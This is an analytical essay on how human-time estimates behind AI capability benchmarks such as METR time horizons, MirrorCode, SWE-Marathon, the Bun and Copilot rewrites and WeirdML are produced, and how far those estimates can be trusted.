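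AI systems' results provide a partial check on the time labels. If most systems fail at a task labelled as one hour, or complete one labelled as 40 hours, the label may be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that readers look at diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as tests expand to include longer tasks, and METR's November update includes time-horizon diagnostics in an appendix. But the label may be correct and the task unusually hard or easy for AI systems. If METR corrected its human times to fit the AI results, human time would seem to predict AI success very well only because of the correction.

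A better check would be to have experts estimate how long a set of long tasks would take, then time people on a random sample of them. METR did something similar when it corrected an AI model's estimates for the NanoGPT speedrun. For one-month tasks, getting one success on each of five would cost about $167,000 at $100 an hour and a 50% success rate. Because single attempts vary so much, the average correction would still be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, even if the experts' estimates had no random errors. That is barely precise enough to detect a twofold error. The five long tasks with measured baselines in the January tests could provide some of this evidence more cheaply if someone estimated their lengths before seeing how long people took.

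## Rebuilding whole programs: human time in weeks and months

The longest tasks in METR's January tests take people about 30 hours. Other evaluators, and some software companies, have asked AI systems to build or rewrite whole programs, which would take people weeks, months or years. The human times for these projects are estimates, because timing people on work this long is expensive.

### MirrorCode

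Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR and public since at least April 2026, tests whether AI systems can rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, cryptography software and programming language interpreters.

The AI system gets the program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can try any command and see what the program prints, but it can't go online. It also has to decide how to organise the new code.

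Epoch AI runs the finished program on hundreds or thousands of tests and checks that its output exactly matches the original's. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the AI system while it works, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail. Epoch also removes the original program before scoring, so the new one can't pass its inputs to the original and copy the output.

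The original program defines the correct output, so evaluators can judge the quality of a rebuilt version without imagining what an expert would have produced. They still need the expert to measure the task's length, which is the time an expert would take to do it.

### gotree: 2 to 17 weeks

One of the 25 programs is gotree, a toolkit for working with phylogenetic trees (diagrams of how species are related). It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. MirrorCode, by a team from Epoch and METR, estimates that an engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks.

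Epoch AI's summary of the result introduces the range with the words "we believe" and cites no calculation, survey or trial to support it. It also doesn't specify the engineer's experience. Someone who has written phylogenetics software in Go, the language of the original, would start far ahead of an equally skilled engineer who first had to learn what the 40 commands were for.

At 40 hours a week, the range of 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours. To write a 16,000-line program in 80 hours, an engineer would have to produce 200 lines an hour. That leaves very little time for trying out commands and tracking down wrong output, so the low end seems to require someone who already knows the field or who can write a much shorter program. At 680 hours, the rate is about 24 lines an hour, which leaves plenty of time to learn.

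The range may be too narrow. Its geometric midpoint is about six weeks, and each end differs from that by a factor of 2.9, close to the spread METR found between people timed on the same task. Ordinary differences between engineers could therefore account for the whole range, even if the MirrorCode team knew exactly how long a typical engineer would take. If the range is also meant to allow for errors in the team's judgment, it should probably be wider.

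The engineer's time also depends on the standard they have to meet. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Under MirrorCode's rule they did not solve the task, although Epoch reasonably treats them as near-perfect. The last few mismatches in a project like this can take a long time to find, so an engineer who could stop after passing 2,000 tests might finish well before one who had to pass them all. The fair comparison for these AI versions is with the engineer who could stop at 2,000.

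### What the result means at each end

The AI result looks quite different depending on which end of the range is right:

| | If a person needs 2 weeks | If a person needs 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Human working hours | 80 | 680 |
| Human hours per hour of AI running time | 6 | 49 |
| Human cost at $100 an hour | $8,000 | $68,000 |
| Human cost compared with the AI's $251 | 32 times | 271 times |

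Deciding whether to give such a job to a person or a model doesn't require a better estimate. At $100 an hour, $251 buys about two and a half hours of an engineer's time, and nobody thinks a person could rebuild gotree that quickly.

The range matters much more for measuring AI progress. The high end is 8.5 times the low end, or about 3.1 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at METR's rate of 131 days per doubling. Someone who put this result on METR's chart could conclude that AI had reached either two-week tasks or four-month tasks, depending on which end they used.

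Even the low end is longer than anything in METR's January tests, but one program is not enough to work out a time horizon. MirrorCode also suits AI systems well, because the original program fully specifies what the new one should do and the AI system can score itself on the visible tests at any time. A two-week project in an ordinary company usually comes with vague instructions and coworkers who change their minds, and Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

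### Larger programs and a 19-day run

The hardest MirrorCode programs would take a person weeks to months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One of the larger ones is pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has about 61,000 lines. At the speeds implied by the gotree range, an engineer would take between 8 and 65 weeks to write it.

Epoch lets AI systems spend far more on these tasks than most benchmarks do. One run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, and the AI system worked for 19 days without human help. Epoch mentions this run to show how large a budget it allows, so the figures are not evidence that the program passed its tests. They are also weak evidence of how long a human would take. The run lasted about 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only ten times as much, so even for AI systems, running time is a poor guide to the amount of work.

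At $100 an hour, $2,600 pays for 26 hours of an engineer's time. If the task would take a person even one month, the run cost less than a sixth of what the person would. On the current leaderboard, Epoch stops each attempt after seven days or 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). A run like this would no longer fit within those limits, while the engineer in this comparison has no time limit.

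### If the model has seen the original

MirrorCode's programs are open source, so their original code was probably in the AI models' training data. If a model has memorized how gotree works, it has an advantage that the engineers in the comparison are not supposed to have.

Epoch AI tested the models for signs that they had memorised the programs' code. AI systems rebuilt several programs for which the test found no such signs, and failed to rebuild some for which it found them. Epoch concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but cannot rule out that it helped. It has also kept its versions of three of the 25 tasks private. This prevents people from training on those versions, but not on the original programs, which are public.

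If a model partly remembers gotree, it should be compared with someone who has worked on gotree before, and that person would need much less than 17 weeks. Their advantage over a newcomer would presumably be smaller than the one METR's maintainers had over contractors on small repairs, because a contractor rebuilding a whole program has to learn the project only once and can use that knowledge for the rest of the job. But a former gotree developer might well finish near the low end of the range, or below it.

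### SWE-Marathon: estimates from the task authors

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of work, with 20 large projects. Some involve rewriting an existing program in another language, and others involve building a working copy of a product such as Slack or Excel, training a small language model, or making code run faster. Desai and colleagues estimate that each project would take a human 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks.

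These estimates came from the eleven contributors who wrote the 20 tasks. Each had to submit a time estimate with the proposal, along with the instructions, the tests and a reference solution. Desai and colleagues describe in detail how they checked that each task was solvable and hard to cheat on, but they don't describe any method for the time estimates or any comparison with human attempts.

Task authors know where the difficulties are, which helps them estimate how long a task would take. But the same knowledge may make it hard for them to imagine starting from nothing, which could make their estimates too low. They also wanted their tasks to be as long as possible, since Desai and colleagues chose the final 20 partly for length, and this could make their estimates too high. Without a timed attempt, there is no way to tell which influence was stronger.

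Judging by line counts, at least one estimate seems far too low. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, in the language Rust. The reference version has about 216,000 lines. No estimate is above 400 hours, or ten working weeks, so the expert would have to write at least 540 lines an hour, nearly three times the fastest rate in the gotree range. At gotree's rates, the same amount of code would take between 1,080 and 9,180 hours, and the upper figure is more than four and a half person-years.

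The expert might write a much smaller program that still passes the tests, and could use the original Kubernetes code as a guide. Even so, the estimates for small and large programs seem too close together. Another task, converting a small blog application to Rust, starts from about 4,000 lines, and its estimate must be at least 40 hours. The Kubernetes reference is 54 times as long, but its estimate can be at most ten times as high. Desai and colleagues note that effort doesn't rise in proportion to a program's size, and larger programs normally need more hours per line, which makes the mismatch worse.

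None of the 13 tested combinations of AI model and software completed more than 30% of the tasks, partly because the AI systems had only 2 to 10 hours per task and did not know the limit. Of 526 failures that Desai and colleagues classified, 165 happened because time ran out. The human figure is for someone who works until the project is finished, so a failure here can mean that the AI system was too slow rather than that it lacked an ability the expert has.

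Another AI system, building a C compiler, passed 778 of the 780 visible tests and submitted its work, which counted as a failure. The compiler seemed nearly finished, though it was not quite as close to passing as Opus 4.7's gotree. Whether such a result "does 400 hours of human work" depends a good deal on what someone would pay for a compiler with a few known faults.

Other papers soon repeat estimates like these. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of biological data analysis, describes SWE-Marathon as having the longest reported tasks and cites the 40–400 hours, which it calls an estimate, as support. It also cites 10 to 40 hours of expert work per problem for GeneBench-Pro, a genetics benchmark, and that figure also comes from the benchmark's creators.

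### Bun: three engineers for a year

Using real projects avoids the question of whether a test resembles ordinary work. The drawback is that someone who has just watched an AI system do the job usually estimates afterwards how long it would have taken a person.

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks that Rust would prevent or catch early. In May 2026, Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 convert all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

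Bun had unusually good tests. They contain about a million individual checks and are written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. Sumner merged the Rust version once it had passed all the tests on every platform. Users and developers later found 19 new faults, which the team fixed.

Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code thoroughly about a year, or 6,000 hours in total. METR's scale is based on workers with little prior knowledge of the code, so the 6,000-hour figure can't be placed on it directly. A team of contractors new to the code would need longer.

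Much of the work could also be split up. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and the AI agents first translated them separately, following a shared guide. If 6,000 hours were spread evenly across the files, each would take about four hours. Under METR's rule, a job consisting only of such translations would count as a four-hour task repeated 1,448 times.

But translation was the quick part. On 4 May, the first full day, the agents added nearly 800,000 lines, none of which worked yet. They spent most of the remaining time getting the pieces to compile together and fixing failed tests, which is more serial work. The 6,000 hours include both kinds of work, and Sumner's estimate doesn't separate them.

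At $100 an hour, three engineers would cost $600,000 for the year, or 3.6 times the AI bill. This advantage is much smaller than in the gotree case, and it would nearly disappear if the human time were overestimated threefold. The comparison also leaves out the time of Sumner, who spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting the instructions they worked from.

### GitHub's Copilot: a team for a year or two

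GitHub also used AI to help rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust took about 14.5 weeks. GitHub made the change in 128 steps, had people review the code, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports the engineer's estimate that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Headlines then credited the project to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). That description leaves out the colleagues who supported the engineer, so it wrongly compares one person working alone with a team.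 Nobody has published those colleagues' hours.

One to two years of work by "a whole team" is 3 to 6 person-years if the team has three people and 8 to 16 if it has eight. Without the team's size, the human figure is uncertain by a factor of about five, not much narrower than the range for gotree. The comparison is clearer in calendar time. If the engineer is right, the rewrite was 3.6 to 7.2 times as fast as the team would have been.

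The four estimates can be compared by the amount of code that they expect from a person in an hour:

| Project | Lines of code | Estimated human time | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | 16,000 | 80–680 hours | 24–200 |
| Kubernetes in SWE-Marathon | 216,000 | at most 400 hours | at least 540 |
| Bun | 535,496 | 6,000 hours | 89 |
| Copilot, assuming a team of five | 800,000 | 10,000–20,000 hours | 40–80 |

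Lines are only a rough measure of work. The Rust version of Bun has about 780,000 lines, which suggests that the same program can be much longer in one language than in another, though that count may include comments. Engineers converting Bun or Copilot could also read the old code, so they would probably write faster than someone rebuilding gotree from its output. Still, three of the four estimates overlap or come close, and the Kubernetes figure is several times faster than the estimates for the two real rewrites.

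### Why nobody can check these figures

People normally find out whether a forecast of a project's length was right by doing the project. That will never happen for Bun and Copilot, because AI agents have already done the work and no company will pay three engineers to spend a year repeating it. Engineers who tried could look at the finished Rust version, and keeping it from them would make the experiment even less like a real job.

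Neither company would have started its rewrite without AI, so there is also no abandoned human project to compare with. Sumner writes that "we never would've done that" and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), GitHub's own account, says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The 6,000 hours are therefore the length of the job, not the time Bun's team saved. Epoch AI similarly treats estimates made by AI models as an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

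The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites by people typically overrun. A team expects to need nine months, but its colleagues keep adding features to the old program, which the team then has to copy. The rewrite ends up taking 18 months, or more than two years. Sumner's estimate assumes that Bun would stop adding features and fixing bugs for the whole year, which is one reason Sumner thought it unrealistic. Without that freeze, the estimate would have to be higher.

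The people who made these estimates also had some stake in the result. Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model that rewrote it, and Sumner, who works there, discloses this at the start of the article. GitHub sells the Copilot agent that helped with its own rewrite. A higher estimate of human time makes both products look better. The estimates aren't necessarily exaggerated, but the people who made them didn't face the usual pressure on engineers to estimate low to get a project approved.

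### How accurate experts' estimates are

*A Review of Software Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of software projects ran over their planned effort or schedule. The average overrun in most surveys was 30–40%. Experts therefore usually underestimate the time a project will take, but on average their errors are not enormous.

If Sumner's 6,000-hour estimate for Bun were too low by the usual 30–40%, the job would have taken 7,800 to 8,400 hours, or about 16 months for three engineers. At $100 an hour, the human cost would rise from $600,000 to between $780,000 and $840,000, about five times the AI bill. On METR's trend, AI progress makes up a difference of that size in about two months. The same correction would change the gotree estimate from 2–17 weeks to roughly 3–24 weeks, a change much smaller than the width of the range.

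That correction is uncertain. The surveys cover projects that companies went ahead with, and companies are more likely to approve a project when someone has underestimated it. This doesn't apply to Sumner, who had no project to get approved. Managers can also cut features when a project runs late, which makes the original estimate look more accurate than it was. Individual projects also vary widely around the average, with some finishing early and others taking several times as long as planned.

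Expert estimates can also be inconsistent regardless of anyone's motives. In *Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced professionals estimate 60 tasks over three months, and included six of the tasks twice without telling them. The same person's two estimates for a task differed by 71% on average. By that measure, an engineer who estimates six weeks for gotree today might estimate ten weeks next month without having learned anything new about it. Averaging several people's estimates would reduce this kind of error, but the published figures for Bun and Copilot each come from one person.

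Past projects can help estimators if they are similar enough. In *Top-down and bottom-up expert estimation of software development effort* (2004), Jørgensen recorded seven teams as each estimated two projects. Teams that estimated a project as a whole seemed to do so accurately only when they could recall a very similar completed project. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging for MirrorCode, because hardly anyone has rebuilt a 16,000-line program from its output alone, so estimators have few similar projects to recall.

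The estimate for Bun, three engineers for a year, may be easier to check because Bun itself began as a conversion by hand. In 2021, Sumner translated part of another program, esbuild, from Go to Zig line by line, and later drew on that experience in deciding to convert all of Bun at once instead of gradually. If anyone still has a record of the hours the earlier conversion took, dividing its length in lines by those hours would give a rate to compare with the 89 lines an hour that the estimate implies.

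Researchers could also time people on a sample. Bun's old Zig files still exist, and Sumner tried the AI agents on just three of them before the full conversion. Engineers without AI could translate 30 files chosen at random, which at four hours each would take about 120 hours and cost $12,000. This would test the first stage of the estimate fairly well, but it would leave out the stage of making 1,448 translated files work together. The agents spent most of their 11 days on that stage, and it is probably where a human team would be most likely to fall behind schedule.

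## Human time estimated by AI models

The published estimates for Bun and Copilot each came from one engineer who knew the project. An AI model can estimate human time for thousands of pieces of work, including work no expert has looked at. These estimates also cost very little, whereas getting three timed successes on a single eight-hour task costs about $4,800.

### The procedure

An evaluator can ask the model to estimate how long a task would take a human from a description, before anyone has started the task, or from finished work, such as a set of code changes or the transcript of an AI agent's session. Finished work shows what the solution involved but may not show the attempts that failed.

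As in any comparison with an imagined expert, the instructions have to specify who the expert is and whether they can use AI. The instructions should also define working time, since an engineer may spend hours waiting for tests to run or for a colleague to review the code.

Models often disagree, so evaluators usually ask several and combine the answers. If three models estimate 4, 6 and 10 hours, the median is 6. The median limits the effect of one strange answer, but it can't correct an error that all three models share.

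### Forty-one contributors to Codex

Epoch AI used this method to study the engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's code is public, and developers propose changes to it through pull requests. Epoch collected 7,524 accepted pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would take to produce each change. They read the description, the commit messages and a sample of the changed code. Epoch told them to assume that the engineer already knew the codebase, and to give small estimates for large but mechanical changes such as renaming. The models had to go through the steps of the work and then estimate the total directly, because adding up the steps could count overlapping work twice.

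For each pull request, Epoch took the median of the three estimates and divided those hours equally among the days people worked on it. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day. If the total is over 24, the contributor produced more that day than a skilled engineer could have produced in 24 hours without AI.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
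| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days over 24 hours rose from 2% to 8% in a year. The 2% is an unreliable baseline because it represents only two days out of 101. The share was about 1% over all of 2025, and nearly all of the increase came in 2026.

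The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between their estimates on a log scale. Their estimates in hours differed more, and on the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

An error of that size would change the result considerably. If the work took twice as long as the models estimated, every day with an estimated 12 or more hours of work would actually contain at least 24, and the latest share would be 25% instead of 8%. The increase since the second quarter of 2025 would be proportionally much smaller, from 15% to 25% instead of from 2% to 8%.

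Some of these days may have little to do with AI. Epoch inferred the working days from the dates on the code and had no independent record to check them against, so an engineer who worked on a change for a week but recorded it all on Friday would seem to have done 40 hours of work in one day. Recording work late could explain some of the long days in every quarter, but it would explain the increase only if engineers had changed how they record their work.

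As with Bun, engineers without AI would have built less or built differently, so Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a feature in 8 hours that would take 30 hours by hand, an apparent saving of 22 hours. If the engineer would otherwise have built a simpler version in 10 hours, the actual saving is only 2 hours, plus the added value of the fuller version. The bound holds only if the models' estimates are not too low.

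The full feature is still a 30-hour task. But Epoch's expert already knows the code, so these figures are not directly comparable with METR's, which come from workers with little prior context.

### WeirdML

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks. In one, a program has to work out which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of points. The benchmark's maker could not afford to time people on the tasks, so GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long people would take.

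The four models estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI help would take to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each task. Under their instructions, the researcher could search the web and experiment freely, but could submit only five programs for scoring. The models also saw examples of code that had achieved various scores.

The maker then fitted success curves like METR's to the results of ten AI models. The 50% horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8 months). METR's doubling time is 131 days, or about 4.3 months, so the two trends are similar even though the tasks and the sources of the human times differed.

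The individual horizons are much less certain. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The maker also estimated the human times for three tasks before seeing the models' answers. These estimates were lower than the models' by a factor of 3 for a score of 25% and a factor of 8 for a score of 95%. One reason was that a person with weeks to work could find shortcuts, such as labelling the data by hand.

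Dividing Opus 4.6's 38 hours by 3 to 8 gives about 5 to 13 hours, a range that includes METR's estimate of 12 hours for the same model. WeirdML's creator thought this agreement was probably a coincidence.

The models' estimates were further from the maker's at higher scores, so correcting them also changes the trend, raising the doubling time to 5.7 months. That gives about 5.6 doublings instead of 6.7 over the 32 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. One of the apparent doublings may therefore have come from the estimates rather than from better AI systems.

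GPT-5's horizon was shorter when only a high score counted as success. If human time were a good guide to difficulty, the horizon should have been about the same whichever score was used. The maker suggests that some tasks need a clever idea that is quick to program, while others need a lot of routine code. Both might take a person a day, but AI systems have a larger advantage on routine code.

Using the maker's lower times made this mismatch worse. This only weakly supports the models' uncorrected estimates, because the mismatch might be real and the maker's times are one person's estimates for just three of the 17 tasks.

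### Rewording the question

A time estimate is of little use if it depends heavily on whether the evaluator writes "expert" or "professional". To test for this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long tasks would take, changing a few words of the question at a time over 4,100 separate sessions.

Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" raised Fable's estimates by 3% on average and lowered Sol's by 3%. Changing the verb from "complete" to "finish" had a larger effect, about 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol. These changes are small compared with the differences between models.

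But the two phrases describe nearly the same person. Familiarity with the project is likely to matter much more, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. An evaluator who wants a newcomer's time should say so in the instructions instead of relying on a word like "expert".

Fable estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as Fable itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long as Sol. Both models estimated that they would be no faster than people on short tasks but roughly ten times as fast on long ones. The main exception was OSWorld, which involves operating a computer through its screen, and where both models predicted that human experts would do better.

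The largest gap was for rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs code in the Lua language. Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, which is 4,000 hours, or two person-years. Sol estimated 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a person.

The two estimates for a person are only 4% apart, but they may not be independent. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked about a skilled professional, the models occasionally named the person who had originally done the work. The estimates may therefore be based on how long a well-known program took to develop. Rebuilding it should take less time, because the person would have a finished version to test against and would not have to invent the design.

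### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI adapted this method from METR, which had models estimate human time from transcripts of AI agents' work. According to Epoch, METR found that the models' predictions were consistently within a factor of 2 to 3 of human estimates. Epoch warns that this result doesn't transfer directly to its own study, where the models saw code changes instead of full transcripts. Because METR compared the predictions with people's estimates, the two could also agree and still be wrong if people and models both underestimate a certain kind of work.

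If estimates can be off by up to a factor of three, a task estimated at two working weeks could take anywhere from about three working days to six working weeks. That range is too wide for planning one project, but it may be good enough for sorting thousands of tasks into short, medium and long.

The bias can go in either direction. For the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were 37% below the hours that contributors reported, while the WeirdML estimates were several times higher than the maker's own. The speedrun's contributors spent most of their time on failed ideas, which leave little evidence in the finished code. In WeirdML, the models may have missed shortcuts that a person would look for. If these explanations are right, a correction based on one kind of task could worsen estimates for another.

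Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also compared AI agents' forecasts of their own running times with the measured times. Each agent forecast how long it would take on 222 tasks and then did them in separate sessions. The forecasts were wrong by a typical factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too long. Models may be better at judging human time, since far more has been written about how long people take. Still, the results show that a model can be very good at a task and bad at predicting how long it will take.

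Their earlier tests show why the average error can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast an average of 99 minutes for rebuilding a set of programs and actually took 85. That looks accurate, but it predicted about an hour and a half for most of the programs, however long they took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured this by fitting a line to the logarithms of the times:

log(forecast) = a + b × log(actual time)

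If b is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. For Opus 4.8, b was 0.24, so the forecast was only 1.7 times as long (10^0.24). For GPT-5.5, b was 0.19. If estimates of human time had the same b as Opus 4.8's forecasts, ten doublings in task length would look like 2.4 doublings, and AI progress would seem far slower than it was. The newer agents did much better in the main test, with values of b between 0.89 and 1.12.

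Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also two of Epoch's three judges. Their estimates for the Codex pull requests were probably not this flat, because they could see the finished code and the changes ranged from typo fixes to large features. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake, so the high correlation between their estimates doesn't show how well those estimates track human time.

In the earlier tests, giving models a program's documentation, or the program itself, didn't consistently improve their forecasts either, and it led Sol to predict longer times. When Epoch had its judges reconsider 20 pull requests with more reasoning, the median estimate changed by about 10%. Letting them also read the complete code changes and other files made almost no further difference.

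Models seem to give steadier estimates than people. The professionals Grimstad and Jørgensen tested differed from their own earlier estimates by 71% on average. Steady estimates are useful for comparing one year's work with the next, even if they are consistently too high or too low. A developer who replaces the judging model partway through loses this advantage, because a difference between the two models could look like a change in the work.

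### OpenAI's and Google's own research tasks

In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published success rates for the tasks that their researchers give to AI agents. These tasks are real work, so the concern that benchmark tasks are unusually tidy doesn't apply to them. But nobody does the same tasks by hand for comparison, so the times a human would need are estimates.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) grouped tasks by "the estimated time a human would take" and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI did not specify who or what estimated the human times, or whether the imagined human was a member of the team or a newcomer. An AI model may well have made the estimates, since the classifier was already examining the sessions. If so, the errors described above could affect these figures too.

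The September figures also counted tasks as successful when a person had helped. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That goal allows human direction, so it is a lower standard than doing several days' work alone.

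OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

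Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An hour an expert spends monitoring a training run is evidently much easier for an agent to replace than an hour spent writing that code.

OpenAI also asked its researchers for a comparison that doesn't require estimating hours. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This preference is compatible with a 35% success rate on longer tasks, because a researcher can run several agents at once and lose little time when one fails.

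Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated Google's AI research and development from end to end, although it was automating some parts of the work.

### Naam's argument

The 80% horizons mentioned earlier, 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, come from the writer Ramez Naam. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares them with predictions of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

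Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities because their makers choose tasks that a computer can score, while real work is less clear-cut. The gap is even larger for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Naam calculates that the task lengths it forecast were over 100 times too long. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

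The predicted horizons are uncertain. They rely on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise on Epoch's index. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, though the internal data include more recent models.

Part of the gap may exist because METR times workers who have little context. If OpenAI's and Google's times are for researchers who know the project, a contractor would need longer than 16 and nine minutes, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The simplest way to convert both times is to multiply them by 10, the factor Naam accepts, or by 5 to 18, METR's range.

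METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests another way to make the conversion. Contractors needed an extra 64 to 88 minutes on the three problems that took maintainers five minutes, and an extra 93 minutes on the 20-minute problem. The extra time was fairly similar, as if newcomers needed about 80 minutes to learn how things worked, regardless of the task. Four problems are too few to establish this, but if it is true, a newcomer's relative disadvantage would shrink as tasks get longer.

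| How much longer a contractor takes | Remaining gap, OpenAI | Remaining gap, Google |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times as long | 6.6 times | 8.2 times |
| 10 times as long | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 18 times as long | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 80 minutes longer | 5.5 times | 4.1 times |

The choice of person could therefore explain much of the gap, but none of these conversions removes all of it. If OpenAI's times are already for newcomers, no conversion is needed and the whole gap must have other causes.

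Errors in the estimated times could make the gap larger or smaller. If an AI model supplied OpenAI's human times and they were three times too long, as the lowest scores in WeirdML might suggest, the true 80% horizon would be about five minutes and the gap about 100-fold. If the times were 37% too short, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the horizon would be 25 minutes and the gap 21-fold.

### Why 80% and 50% give different pictures

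METR's success curve can be fitted to the two groups of tasks in OpenAI's November update, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges). This gives a rough horizon for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| β (steepness of the curve) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
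| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon happens to match Naam's figure, although Naam adjusted the data for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and this calculation makes no such adjustment. The horizon is also very imprecise, because the calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could put the horizon between 13 and 21 minutes.

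The 50% horizon is more reliable because it is closer to the tasks in the data. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's conclusion that real-world progress is slow may therefore hold for work that agents have to get right nearly every time, but not for work where succeeding half the time is useful.

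The curve became less steep because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Combining very different kinds of work can also make a curve shallow, since agents may fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. OpenAI's method of estimating human times could also contribute, even if the estimates are right on average.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 133 minutes and a β of 1, so its true 80% horizon is about 33 minutes. Now suppose half of the tasks with any given time estimate really take three times as long, and the other half take a third as long. The agent's 50% horizon would stay the same, but its 80% horizon would appear to be only 23 minutes, because some of the tasks estimated to be short are really long. METR's times contain errors too, so this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

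At 50% success, the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's tasks is about half as large. With a β of 1, Naam's predicted 80% horizon of 8.8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 35 hours, or 16 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in OpenAI's data. The gap shrinks to 1.6 times if contractors take ten times as long as OpenAI's researchers on every task, but to about 10 times if they take only an extra 80 minutes per task. OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by timing a few of its researchers and some newly hired engineers on the same tasks of two to four hours.

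## Reviewing a million-line codebase

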